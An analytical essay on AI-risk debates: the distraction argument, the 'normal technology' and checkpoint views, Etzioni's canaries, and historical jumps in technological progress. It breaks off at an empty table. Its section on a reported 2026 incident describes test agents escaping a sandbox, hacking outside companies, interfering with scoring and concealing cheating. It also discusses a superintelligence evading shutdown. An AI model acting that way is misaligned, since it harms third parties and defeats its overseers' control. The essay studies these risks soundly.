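Nanotechnology's most visionary promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, and Nordmann and Rip also suspected that they did so because philosophers make a prediction more credible by discussing it. They recommended checking the quality of promises before debating their consequences, and dealing with nanotechnologies one at a time, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions. They gave no count of existing papers on current and futuristic topics, so their claim of an imbalance rests on examples.

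Later writers mostly tried to separate useful from wasteful speculation. Nordmann went further and argued that governing new technologies does not require anticipating the future. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replied that this treats all anticipation as prediction. People can also examine a vision of the future to ask whether it is plausible and who would want it, which is close to the reality check that Nordmann and Rip had recommended. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023) defends speculation as preparation, because it can turn up research questions and develop concepts before anyone needs them. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) proposes matching the method of ethical assessment to the maturity of the technology, and *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) extends the call for reality checks to quantum technology. These proposals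 narrow the dispute. A little early speculation takes little attention, and Nordmann's objection is strongest when speculation becomes a field's main activity.

### The argument about artificial intelligence

The argument became prominent in AI in 2023, after ChatGPT's release the previous November. In May, leading researchers and company heads signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

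*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the complaint. *Nature*'s editors thought that doomsday talk encourages nations to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use it to look safety-minded and politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

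Mitchell's version doesn't require anyone to be diverting attention on purpose, just that attention is limited. It also depends on her view, stated in the same interview, that AI destroying humanity is very unlikely and speculative. If the chance were substantial, shifting attention to it would be sensible. Much of the dispute over distraction is therefore about how large the risk is, which evidence about newspaper space or research grants cannot settle.

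A British House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation, though it would not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the committee's view, adds an objection from the global South that wealthy countries may be minimising future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that talk of superintelligence diverts funds, helps dominant firms escape regulation and persuades the public to accept present harms. He presents these as observable consequences but does not measure them.

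Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally so that they could test its premises. In their version, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to direct legislation at possible future systems.

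A further premise holds that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from harms that AI causes today.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm, and some of the new money could have paid for work on present harms.

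On the role of executives, they point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the extinction statement. They add that executives have long been prominent in policy debates about other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. The comparison suggests that AI executives would have been prominent anyway, but it doesn't explain why they chose to speak of extinction. Gebru's suspicion of a diversion offers a possible explanation.

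Their evidence about how companies frame the discussion is thin, because it consists of two incidents, which cannot show what companies talk about most of the time. In the first, Google's chief executive in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In the second, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which suggests that the company would rather not discuss harms of any kind.

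The evidence from government action is better, and it suggests that concern about future systems has not kept governments from addressing existing harms. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement.

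Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, they would not necessarily cause distraction, because concern about one danger of a technology can increase concern about its others. They concede that some trade-offs probably exist. For example, someone worried about bias might pay to clean up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development and therefore has a stake in the answer. The conclusion fits the evidence they review, but it mostly reflects a lack of proof. Neither they nor the critics have shown whether talk of extinction causes the four effects. For example, nobody knows how many bills on present harms Newsom would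 have signed without the extinction statement.

Nordmann's own test supports the critics less than they might expect. He thought a scenario deserved scrutiny if it served to justify research that somebody was already funding. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence, and investors fund them to do it. By that standard, artificial general intelligence is a fair subject for public debate, though Nordmann would want people to ask first whether the companies' promise is credible.

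### What happens to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity, other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

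Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For each outcome, they rated whether AI would cause it or be capable of causing it ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the average rating among people who read the existential headlines minus the average in the control group. The number in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected the p-values for testing many hypotheses at once.

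| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised it. Participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

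In the May experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely among Americans. But half of the May sample was British, and the June experiment included no Britons.

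The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They provide much less evidence about what the critics mainly fear. Participants read five headlines once, while the public has lived with this coverage for years. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Their ratings can't show where a foundation sends its grants or how a parliamentary committee uses its time.

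Psychologists who study other dangers have found that this difference matters. The "finite pool of worry", an idea that the climate-risk researcher Elke Weber did much to popularise, holds that people can worry only so much, so a new fear displaces an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic offered a natural test. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Sisco and colleagues (2023), including Weber, measured worry and attention separately. They found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. If AI follows the same pattern, speculative harms could draw attention from existing ones, as Mitchell complained, without reducing the worry that Hoes and Gilardi measured.

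The public seems to pay little attention to the risk of extinction from AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children worked best. The paper also reports that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and several of the others work for advocacy groups that want stronger action on AI risk, including extinction, so the weak response to existential risk does not help their cause. These findings make it hard to believe that extinction risk is distracting the public from existing harms on a large scale.

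Surveys of the public do not rule out distraction among officials. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions largely determine policy. If talk of extinction has drawn attention from existing harms, the evidence should appear in grants, laws and the remits of public bodies.

### Grants, laws and official remits

Erich Grunewald looked for such signs in late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on his review. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on current harms. He considered five lines of evidence and called each weak on its own.

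Grunewald looked first at policy. Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after the extinction statement and still covered bias, privacy, fraud and job displacement. At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential danger, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald counted the summit's agenda as some evidence of crowding out, but thought it weak because a global summit naturally concentrates on global dangers and the organisers had said that other bodies were better placed to handle the rest.

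Grunewald then found that Google searches for most current harms, and for the researchers and organisations working on them, had held steady or grown since the spring. He also fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which he admitted was unrealistic.

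Prominent critics of current AI harms also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge in coverage of extinction risk. Funders continued to support work on current harms. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made major grants to organisations such as the Algorithmic Justice League, and that November ten American philanthropies promised more than 200 million dollars. But grants can take many months to arrange, so a change in priorities might not have shown up yet. Finally, he looked at environmentalism and found no clear sign that climate change had drawn attention away from air pollution. He did not regard that as proof, since air quality in rich countries could have improved for other reasons.

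Grunewald's review covers one unusual year. It makes a sudden collapse of interest in current harms implausible, but it could not detect a slow change. President Trump revoked the review's main example, Biden's executive order on AI, in January 2025. Opposition to regulation displaced both the order's provisions on bias and those on dangerous capabilities.

The clearest institutional evidence for crowding out comes from Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the alarm of 2023, the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias is a documented present harm, but so are fraud, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse, which the new remit covered. The government justified the change by national security and economic growth, and did not claim that the institute needed the staff to prevent extinction. The institute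 set bias aside in favour of security, which includes both current and future dangers.

California offers a longer record, and looking at only one year of it could mislead in either direction. In 2024 Newsom signed the deepfake bills and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. In 2025 he did roughly the reverse, signing a law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish how they manage catastrophic risks and vetoing the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated automated decisions about workers. In September 2026 he signed laws on both frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and AI in the workplace. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* counts 13 bills signed on 30 September alone, including a ban on using student data to train AI and a new version of the vetoed act.

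The new version is much narrower. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the vetoed bill covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees. The new act applies to discipline and dismissal. From July 2027, if an employer relies primarily on an automated system for such a decision, a person must corroborate the output with other information. If automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, a companion law requires employers to say so in their layoff notices.

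Newsom's objection to the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024 was also partly about the burden on companies. In California, then, concern about compliance costs seems to have hindered both kinds of bill more than competition between them did. The state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can address several AI harms at once. A parliament with room for only one AI bill in a session would face a harder choice, and California's record is weak evidence of what it would do.

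One of the new laws addresses a version of a fear on Nordmann's list. In 2007 he cited the worry that machines connected to the brain would invade privacy by reading minds as an example of "if and then". He acknowledged that the ethicists James Moor and John Weckert had been more cautious, suggesting that reading thoughts might be difficult but detecting a state such as anger might be rather easy. California has adopted a rule close to this cautious version. From January 2027 it will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer a worker's emotional state or to collect "neural data", meaning measurements of the nervous system. The early debate may not have influenced the law at all, since vendors were already offering employers a growing range of monitoring tools and the European Union had already banned emotion recognition at work, as National Law Review's *California Governor Signs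 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026) notes.

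## The case for judging by use and waiting for checkpoints

California could write a rule against reading workers' emotions because vendors were already selling tools for it. Some people would wait for similar evidence before worrying much about any technology. They think performance in a test is a poor guide to harm, and that people will have chances to act before the harm happens. One version of this view relies on diffusion, which is usually slow. Another relies on checkpoints, the events that people would see before a catastrophe could happen. People have defended both versions in detail in the debate about AI, and events in 2026 tested them.

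### AI as a "normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the first version in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They were objecting to the habit they saw in both utopian and dystopian writing of treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

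Kapoor and Narayanan applied the idea to AGI soon afterwards on their website, AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that could search the web and use other software while working through a problem, and some commentators thought AGI had arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that it would not matter much if it had. AI affects the economy only as people adopt it, and adoption requires companies to develop useful products, train staff and reorganise work while laws and norms adapt. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread in this way. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

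Kapoor and Narayanan also accuse people who fear AGI of confusing capability with power. Power here means how much a system can affect the world, which depends on its access, money and equipment. A program that runs a simulated power station perfectly can't affect a real one until someone connects it. If people control those connections, they argue, it remains feasible for humanity to stay in control however capable AI becomes.

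This is why they deny that any single capability threshold has special significance. They imagine a successor to o3 with the same design but much more capable. It could play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, and it would meet some definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn a new skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks. Its effects would depend on where and how people used it, so nobody could tell on the day of release whether it would transform anything. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI is "not an actionable event" and note that AI companies have large financial incentives to announce it.

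Kapoor and Narayanan call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, because a bomb either explodes or does not. Reaching it also had immediate effects, as the bomb helped end a war and then reshaped world politics. They expect AGI to have no such clear milestone and no such immediate effects. They add that hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in private companies, know how to build AI systems, so no country could keep the knowledge secret for long or expect a lasting lead.

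The contrast holds for the finished bomb, but it does not settle when people should have become concerned about the bomb. Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum five years before the first explosion, based on a calculation the public never saw. People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the absence of a clear threshold. Kapoor and Narayanan infer that there is no moment to fear, whereas Yudkowsky, in his essay on fire alarms, inferred that there would never be a moment when it was obviously time to start preparing. Both could be right that no signal will come, but they disagree about whether anything sudden could follow, and Kapoor and Narayanan's answer depends heavily on diffusion staying slow.

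The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, rejects six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. These include slow diffusion and the idea that people should not prepare for risks that are too far off. The group reads Kapoor and Narayanan as expecting slow adoption partly because people will worry about safety. On that reading, slow diffusion depends partly on choices, and someone in a hurry could choose to adopt AI sooner.

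Slow diffusion also delays some harms less than others. A hospital has to retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers without any such reorganisation. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods, and that the obstacle for them is turning a break-in into money. Even so, they now think AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, might soon make widespread attacks possible. They call cyber attack an urgent risk because agents can carry it out on their own. They therefore accept that, for cyber attacks, people should act on what AI can do, before it is widely used.

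### The steps before a catastrophe

The checkpoints argument requires only that the particular steps leading to disaster be visible and leave time to intervene, not that diffusion be slow in general. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) made the case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023. Three of the four were academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google. They assumed for the sake of argument that someone had built a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost any cognitive task, and asked what else would have to happen before it could wipe out humanity.

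When one species drives another to extinction, they wrote, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by altering the environment. They looked for the equivalent of each in AI:

- AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chip-making, construction and power generation were all automatic. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.
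- AI cannot hunt people. It could kill large numbers if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build weapons that worked without human control. Richards and colleagues would want to raise the alarm at that point even if the AI involved was fairly stupid.
- AI's effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.

A superintelligence might persuade people to take these steps on its behalf. They proposed to counter this by working on the manipulation that already exists, as companies do when they train staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

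They did not want research on extinction to stop, but they thought it should not be a global priority, since people would know in advance if the risk was becoming more credible. They compared it to an asteroid strike, a known threat to the species that gets relatively little money because it is improbable. Astronomers have found most of the largest asteroids that pass near the Earth and calculated their orbits, so governments have good evidence that none will hit soon. Low spending on deflection is reasonable partly because someone has already paid to look for asteroids. Anyone who relies on checkpoints for AI needs similar monitoring, by people whose job is to notice when a step has been taken.

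Some of the checkpoints would also be hard to notice even if someone were watching for them. Thousands of firms will each decide whether to buy a machine, and each purchase may be sensible by itself, but nobody will vote on whether to automate the whole economy. Building a weapon that fires without human approval is a much better checkpoint, because a government has to decide to do it.

### Recognising a checkpoint and agreeing to act

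Swoboda and colleagues found the checkpoint argument inadequate, as they did the distraction argument. Their reconstruction has five checkpoints: building a superintelligence, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down. It also assumes that people have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint they reach. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shortest version of the argument, writing that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't just notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking more of malicious users than of a superintelligence.

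Swoboda and colleagues think four of the five checkpoints come too late, because they apply only once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would plan and persuade far better than people do. It could make money on financial markets, find unknown flaws in military networks, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. If it could break into those networks, it would not need anyone to grant it access to weapons.

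Much of this objection's force comes from the definition, since a machine that outplans everyone will also outplan whoever is guarding the switch. Richards and colleagues could answer that a machine with stolen money would still have to pay people to dig ore and build power stations, and that those people could refuse. But the objection does expose a gap in their argument, because they mostly treat access as something people decide to give.

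The remaining checkpoint is the decision to build the system. Swoboda and colleagues consider this the most promising one, but it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and all agree not to. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either condition will be met. Models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and researchers who look inside a model can arrive at a plausible but wrong explanation. Companies under competitive pressure also have a reason to play down any dangers they find. No leading laboratory heeded the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues infer from this that laboratories are unlikely to act responsibly when more is at stake.

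The inference that a company that refused to pause in 2023 would also refuse later is weaker than the worry about recognition. The company may have seen no checkpoint in 2023, so its refusal is little evidence of what it would do after a clear sign of danger. *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns in autumn 2026, which is some evidence on the other side. But OpenAI acted alone on its own product, and the prohibition Swoboda and colleagues have in mind would have to bind every developer.

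### Etzioni's canaries

A checkpoint is easiest to test if someone has named it in advance. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed several in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He asked what would show that superintelligence was "around the corner", and called such signs canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air. He excluded victories at games because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine passes as human in conversation, because human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a machine passed it. He named four canaries, whose outcomes have differed.

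One of Etzioni's warning signs was a machine passing a limited version of the Turing test by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic. When he told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do, Alexa had no answer. That warning sign has since appeared. In 2023 Richards and colleagues, who were not alarmists, wrote that existing systems passed as human for the length of a phone call.

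Another canary was human-level driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries passengers without a driver in several American cities. Waymo's researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same places. The cars drive only in areas Waymo has prepared for, so whether this canary has fallen depends on whether human-level driving means driving anywhere.

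Etzioni also named AI doctors as a checkpoint, since they would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Tu and colleagues (2025) at Google had their system, AMIE, and primary-care doctors interview actors posing as patients. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on most measures. But the interviews were by text chat, and the trial covered only part of a doctor's job.

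Etzioni's remaining canary is a machine that formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager who wants independence decides to learn to drive, practises parking and works out what went wrong. This canary is the hardest to judge because Etzioni never specified how much human help would disqualify a machine. In 2024 Sakana AI released a program that proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results, but people gave it a subject and some starting code.

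This record supports the worry about recognition. Etzioni chose his canaries to be concrete, yet reasonable people could still disagree about three of them. The one that clearly fell did not produce agreement that superintelligence was near, and perhaps it should not have, since a system can converse well without being able to do the other things on the list. Developers can also treat a canary as a target. In the discussion below *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization”*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, one commenter warned that puzzles like the one about the trophy have such a rigid format that developers can train a system to pass without the understanding the test was meant to detect.

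In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more careful way to choose checkpoints. A range of experts would identify the advances that matter and together map how those advances depend on one another. An advance that many others depend on is a better warning sign than one that merely impresses people.

Even a well-chosen canary is useful only if it falls early enough. Etzioni wrote that once one fell, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. The LessWrong reply argued that this contradicted his description of the canaries as signs that human-level AI was close. Preparation might take many years, and advice about which designs are safest is useful only before developers have committed to one. The reply compared his plan to funding a disease-control agency only after a local epidemic has begun. *New article from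 Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more hopeful point that anyone who puts driverless cars and AI doctors into practical use will already have had to solve smaller versions of the safety problem. It is unclear whether those solutions would work for more general systems.

Etzioni compared preparing before any warning signs appear to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny probability seem decisive. Richards and colleagues later made the same comparison. The objection is fair to raise against anyone who refuses to discuss probabilities, but it does not apply to someone who thinks the danger is at least as likely as a house fire, which is likely enough that most people buy insurance.

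Etzioni has not changed sides. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes his October 2026 debate with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, whose book he had criticised in 2020. They disagreed about whether that summer's breakout at OpenAI was due to rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need and that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves.

### Harm before release

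The breakout happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyber attacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and reviewed the episode in August, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that some of the assigned tasks were effectively impossible, and that some agents tried to interfere with the scoring or conceal what they had done.

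The victim was a real company with no part in the test. The attacker stole data and remained active for several days, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), and Hugging Face alerted the FBI. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible, according to its own report.

DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and admitted that its models had also broken into three outside organisations. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* later put Anthropic's total at four and added three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during cybersecurity experiments.

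In all these tests, the harm came from evaluation and did not depend on customers using the system. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that harm occurs only after deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly capability could rise in a single field such as cybersecurity, because they gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are.

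The incidents also complicate the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but they obtained it, so part of their power came from their capability. Kapoor and Narayanan can still reply that a better sandbox would have contained the agents, and they say that known methods would have prevented the attack. The distinction is therefore still useful for advising engineers to limit what a system can reach, but it is less useful for prediction, because a system may have more access than its developers meant to give it.

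### An ordinary security failure?

Many security specialists see little new in any of this. They think OpenAI tested hacking software in a poorly isolated environment and should isolate it better. In an editorial, The Korea Times similarly attributes the incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring. It adds that the attacks used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication, and concludes that they "argue for prudence more than panic". A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests that the companies could have done nothing. Computer scientists have known for decades that software with a fixed goal may pursue it by any route that nobody has blocked. The repairs were also conventional. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)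 lists replacing stolen credentials, tightening server controls and making sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes.

The reply is largely right about what caused these incidents. It also answers those who took the agents' behaviour as proof of hostile intent. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still finds reason for concern because they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Data theft harms a company even if the agent responsible had no motives.

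The reply is less comforting about the future, because if the precautions were well known and some leading AI companies still failed to take them, people cannot count on companies to use the next checkpoint well either. Kapoor and Narayanan also disagree with security specialists who think the problem is already solved. They expect today's controls to become inadequate as agents improve, unless companies invest in better ones.

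Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless count the incidents as support for their "continuity hypothesis", that dangerous behaviour appears while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were far from causing serious damage and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. Someone who trusts checkpoints would hope to see this. But the victim raised the alarm, after OpenAI had failed to notice for days. The evidence is also skewed, because agents that hid their tracks well would not appear in it.

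People also disagreed about what the warning meant. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, meaning that developers had not made the system pursue the goals they intended, and they expected worse as agents become more capable. Many security practitioners saw negligence. Both groups want stronger precautions, so they could agree on better sandboxes without settling that disagreement, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether to stop building more capable agents.

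Company heads have since promised the White House new internal controls and outside audits, but the agreement is voluntary. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They are unsure whether the companies will change their behaviour, and they accept the outcome as a test of their theory.

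## How small advances can produce sudden changes in effect

Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis, like any plan to wait for checkpoints, depends on danger growing gradually enough for people to see it coming. Danger can grow suddenly because the capability itself jumps, so that a technology advances as far in one year as it would have in decades at the old rate. It can also grow suddenly while the capability rises smoothly, because the technology has little effect until it is good enough, cheap enough or better than the defences against it. Someone tracking the capability would get little warning of a jump in the capability itself, but could foresee a jump in effect if they knew where the threshold was.

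### Jumps in historical trends

For *Historical Continuity of Progress* (2019), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, including the height of the tallest structure, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of chess programs. At each point in a trend, the group extended the earlier record as a straight line or an exponential curve. It measured a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it represented. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it from around 30 kelvin to over 90, a jump of 140 years.

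*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some trend more than a century ahead and clearly outside any plausible extension of its past. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge and the Paris Gun, a German First World War gun that could fire a shell 25 miles into the air. Twelve of the 38 trends examined had at least one jump of this kind.

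AI Impacts (2015) mostly chose trends that its researchers thought might contain a large jump, and it offered a bounty for suggestions. It therefore treats the figure of a third as a "loose upper bound" on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even in this sample, a given trend had a large, clear jump only about once in a thousand years, but these jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of each trend's total progress.

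The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

How often large jumps appear also depends on what is measured. The 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged two large jumps each, while the six trends in how well a product did its main job had none. Jumps may be rarer where people are already working hard to improve something, though Grace left that question open.

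Nuclear weapons stand out even among the ten events. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump of some 7,000 years. Grace lists four possible reasons:

- They used a newly discovered source of energy, and new sources of energy are rare.
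- The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives.
- Scientists recognised the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale.
- A chain reaction needs a critical mass.

Physics may not fully explain the suddenness. In the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter points out that scaling up uranium and plutonium production was also part of the technical progress. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar from nuclear weapons, though it calls the evidence weak. But for a government that wanted to destroy a city with one aircraft, weight mattered more than cost.

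A jump can also signal faster progress to come. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After 1987, for instance, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. She described this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who see a capability jump have less time to prepare for the next threshold than they would at the old rate.

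### When smooth progress crosses a threshold

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress in crossing speed at the previous rate. Yet the airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, in 1956. Aeroplanes had been improving steadily, but their speed made no difference to transatlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could reach 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for a liner in 1909, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

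Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can go far only if it is launched very fast. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. When the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace argues that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this, because they would have seen rockets improving faster than aircraft and could have calculated the speed a rocket needed to cross an ocean.

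A technology can also have a large effect without any jump in the usual measure. The error rate of AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a short trend. The program's success persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, an effect the error rate did not measure.

### A chain of 32 steps

Some tasks have a threshold because every step has to work. Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*³².

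| Reliability of each step | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
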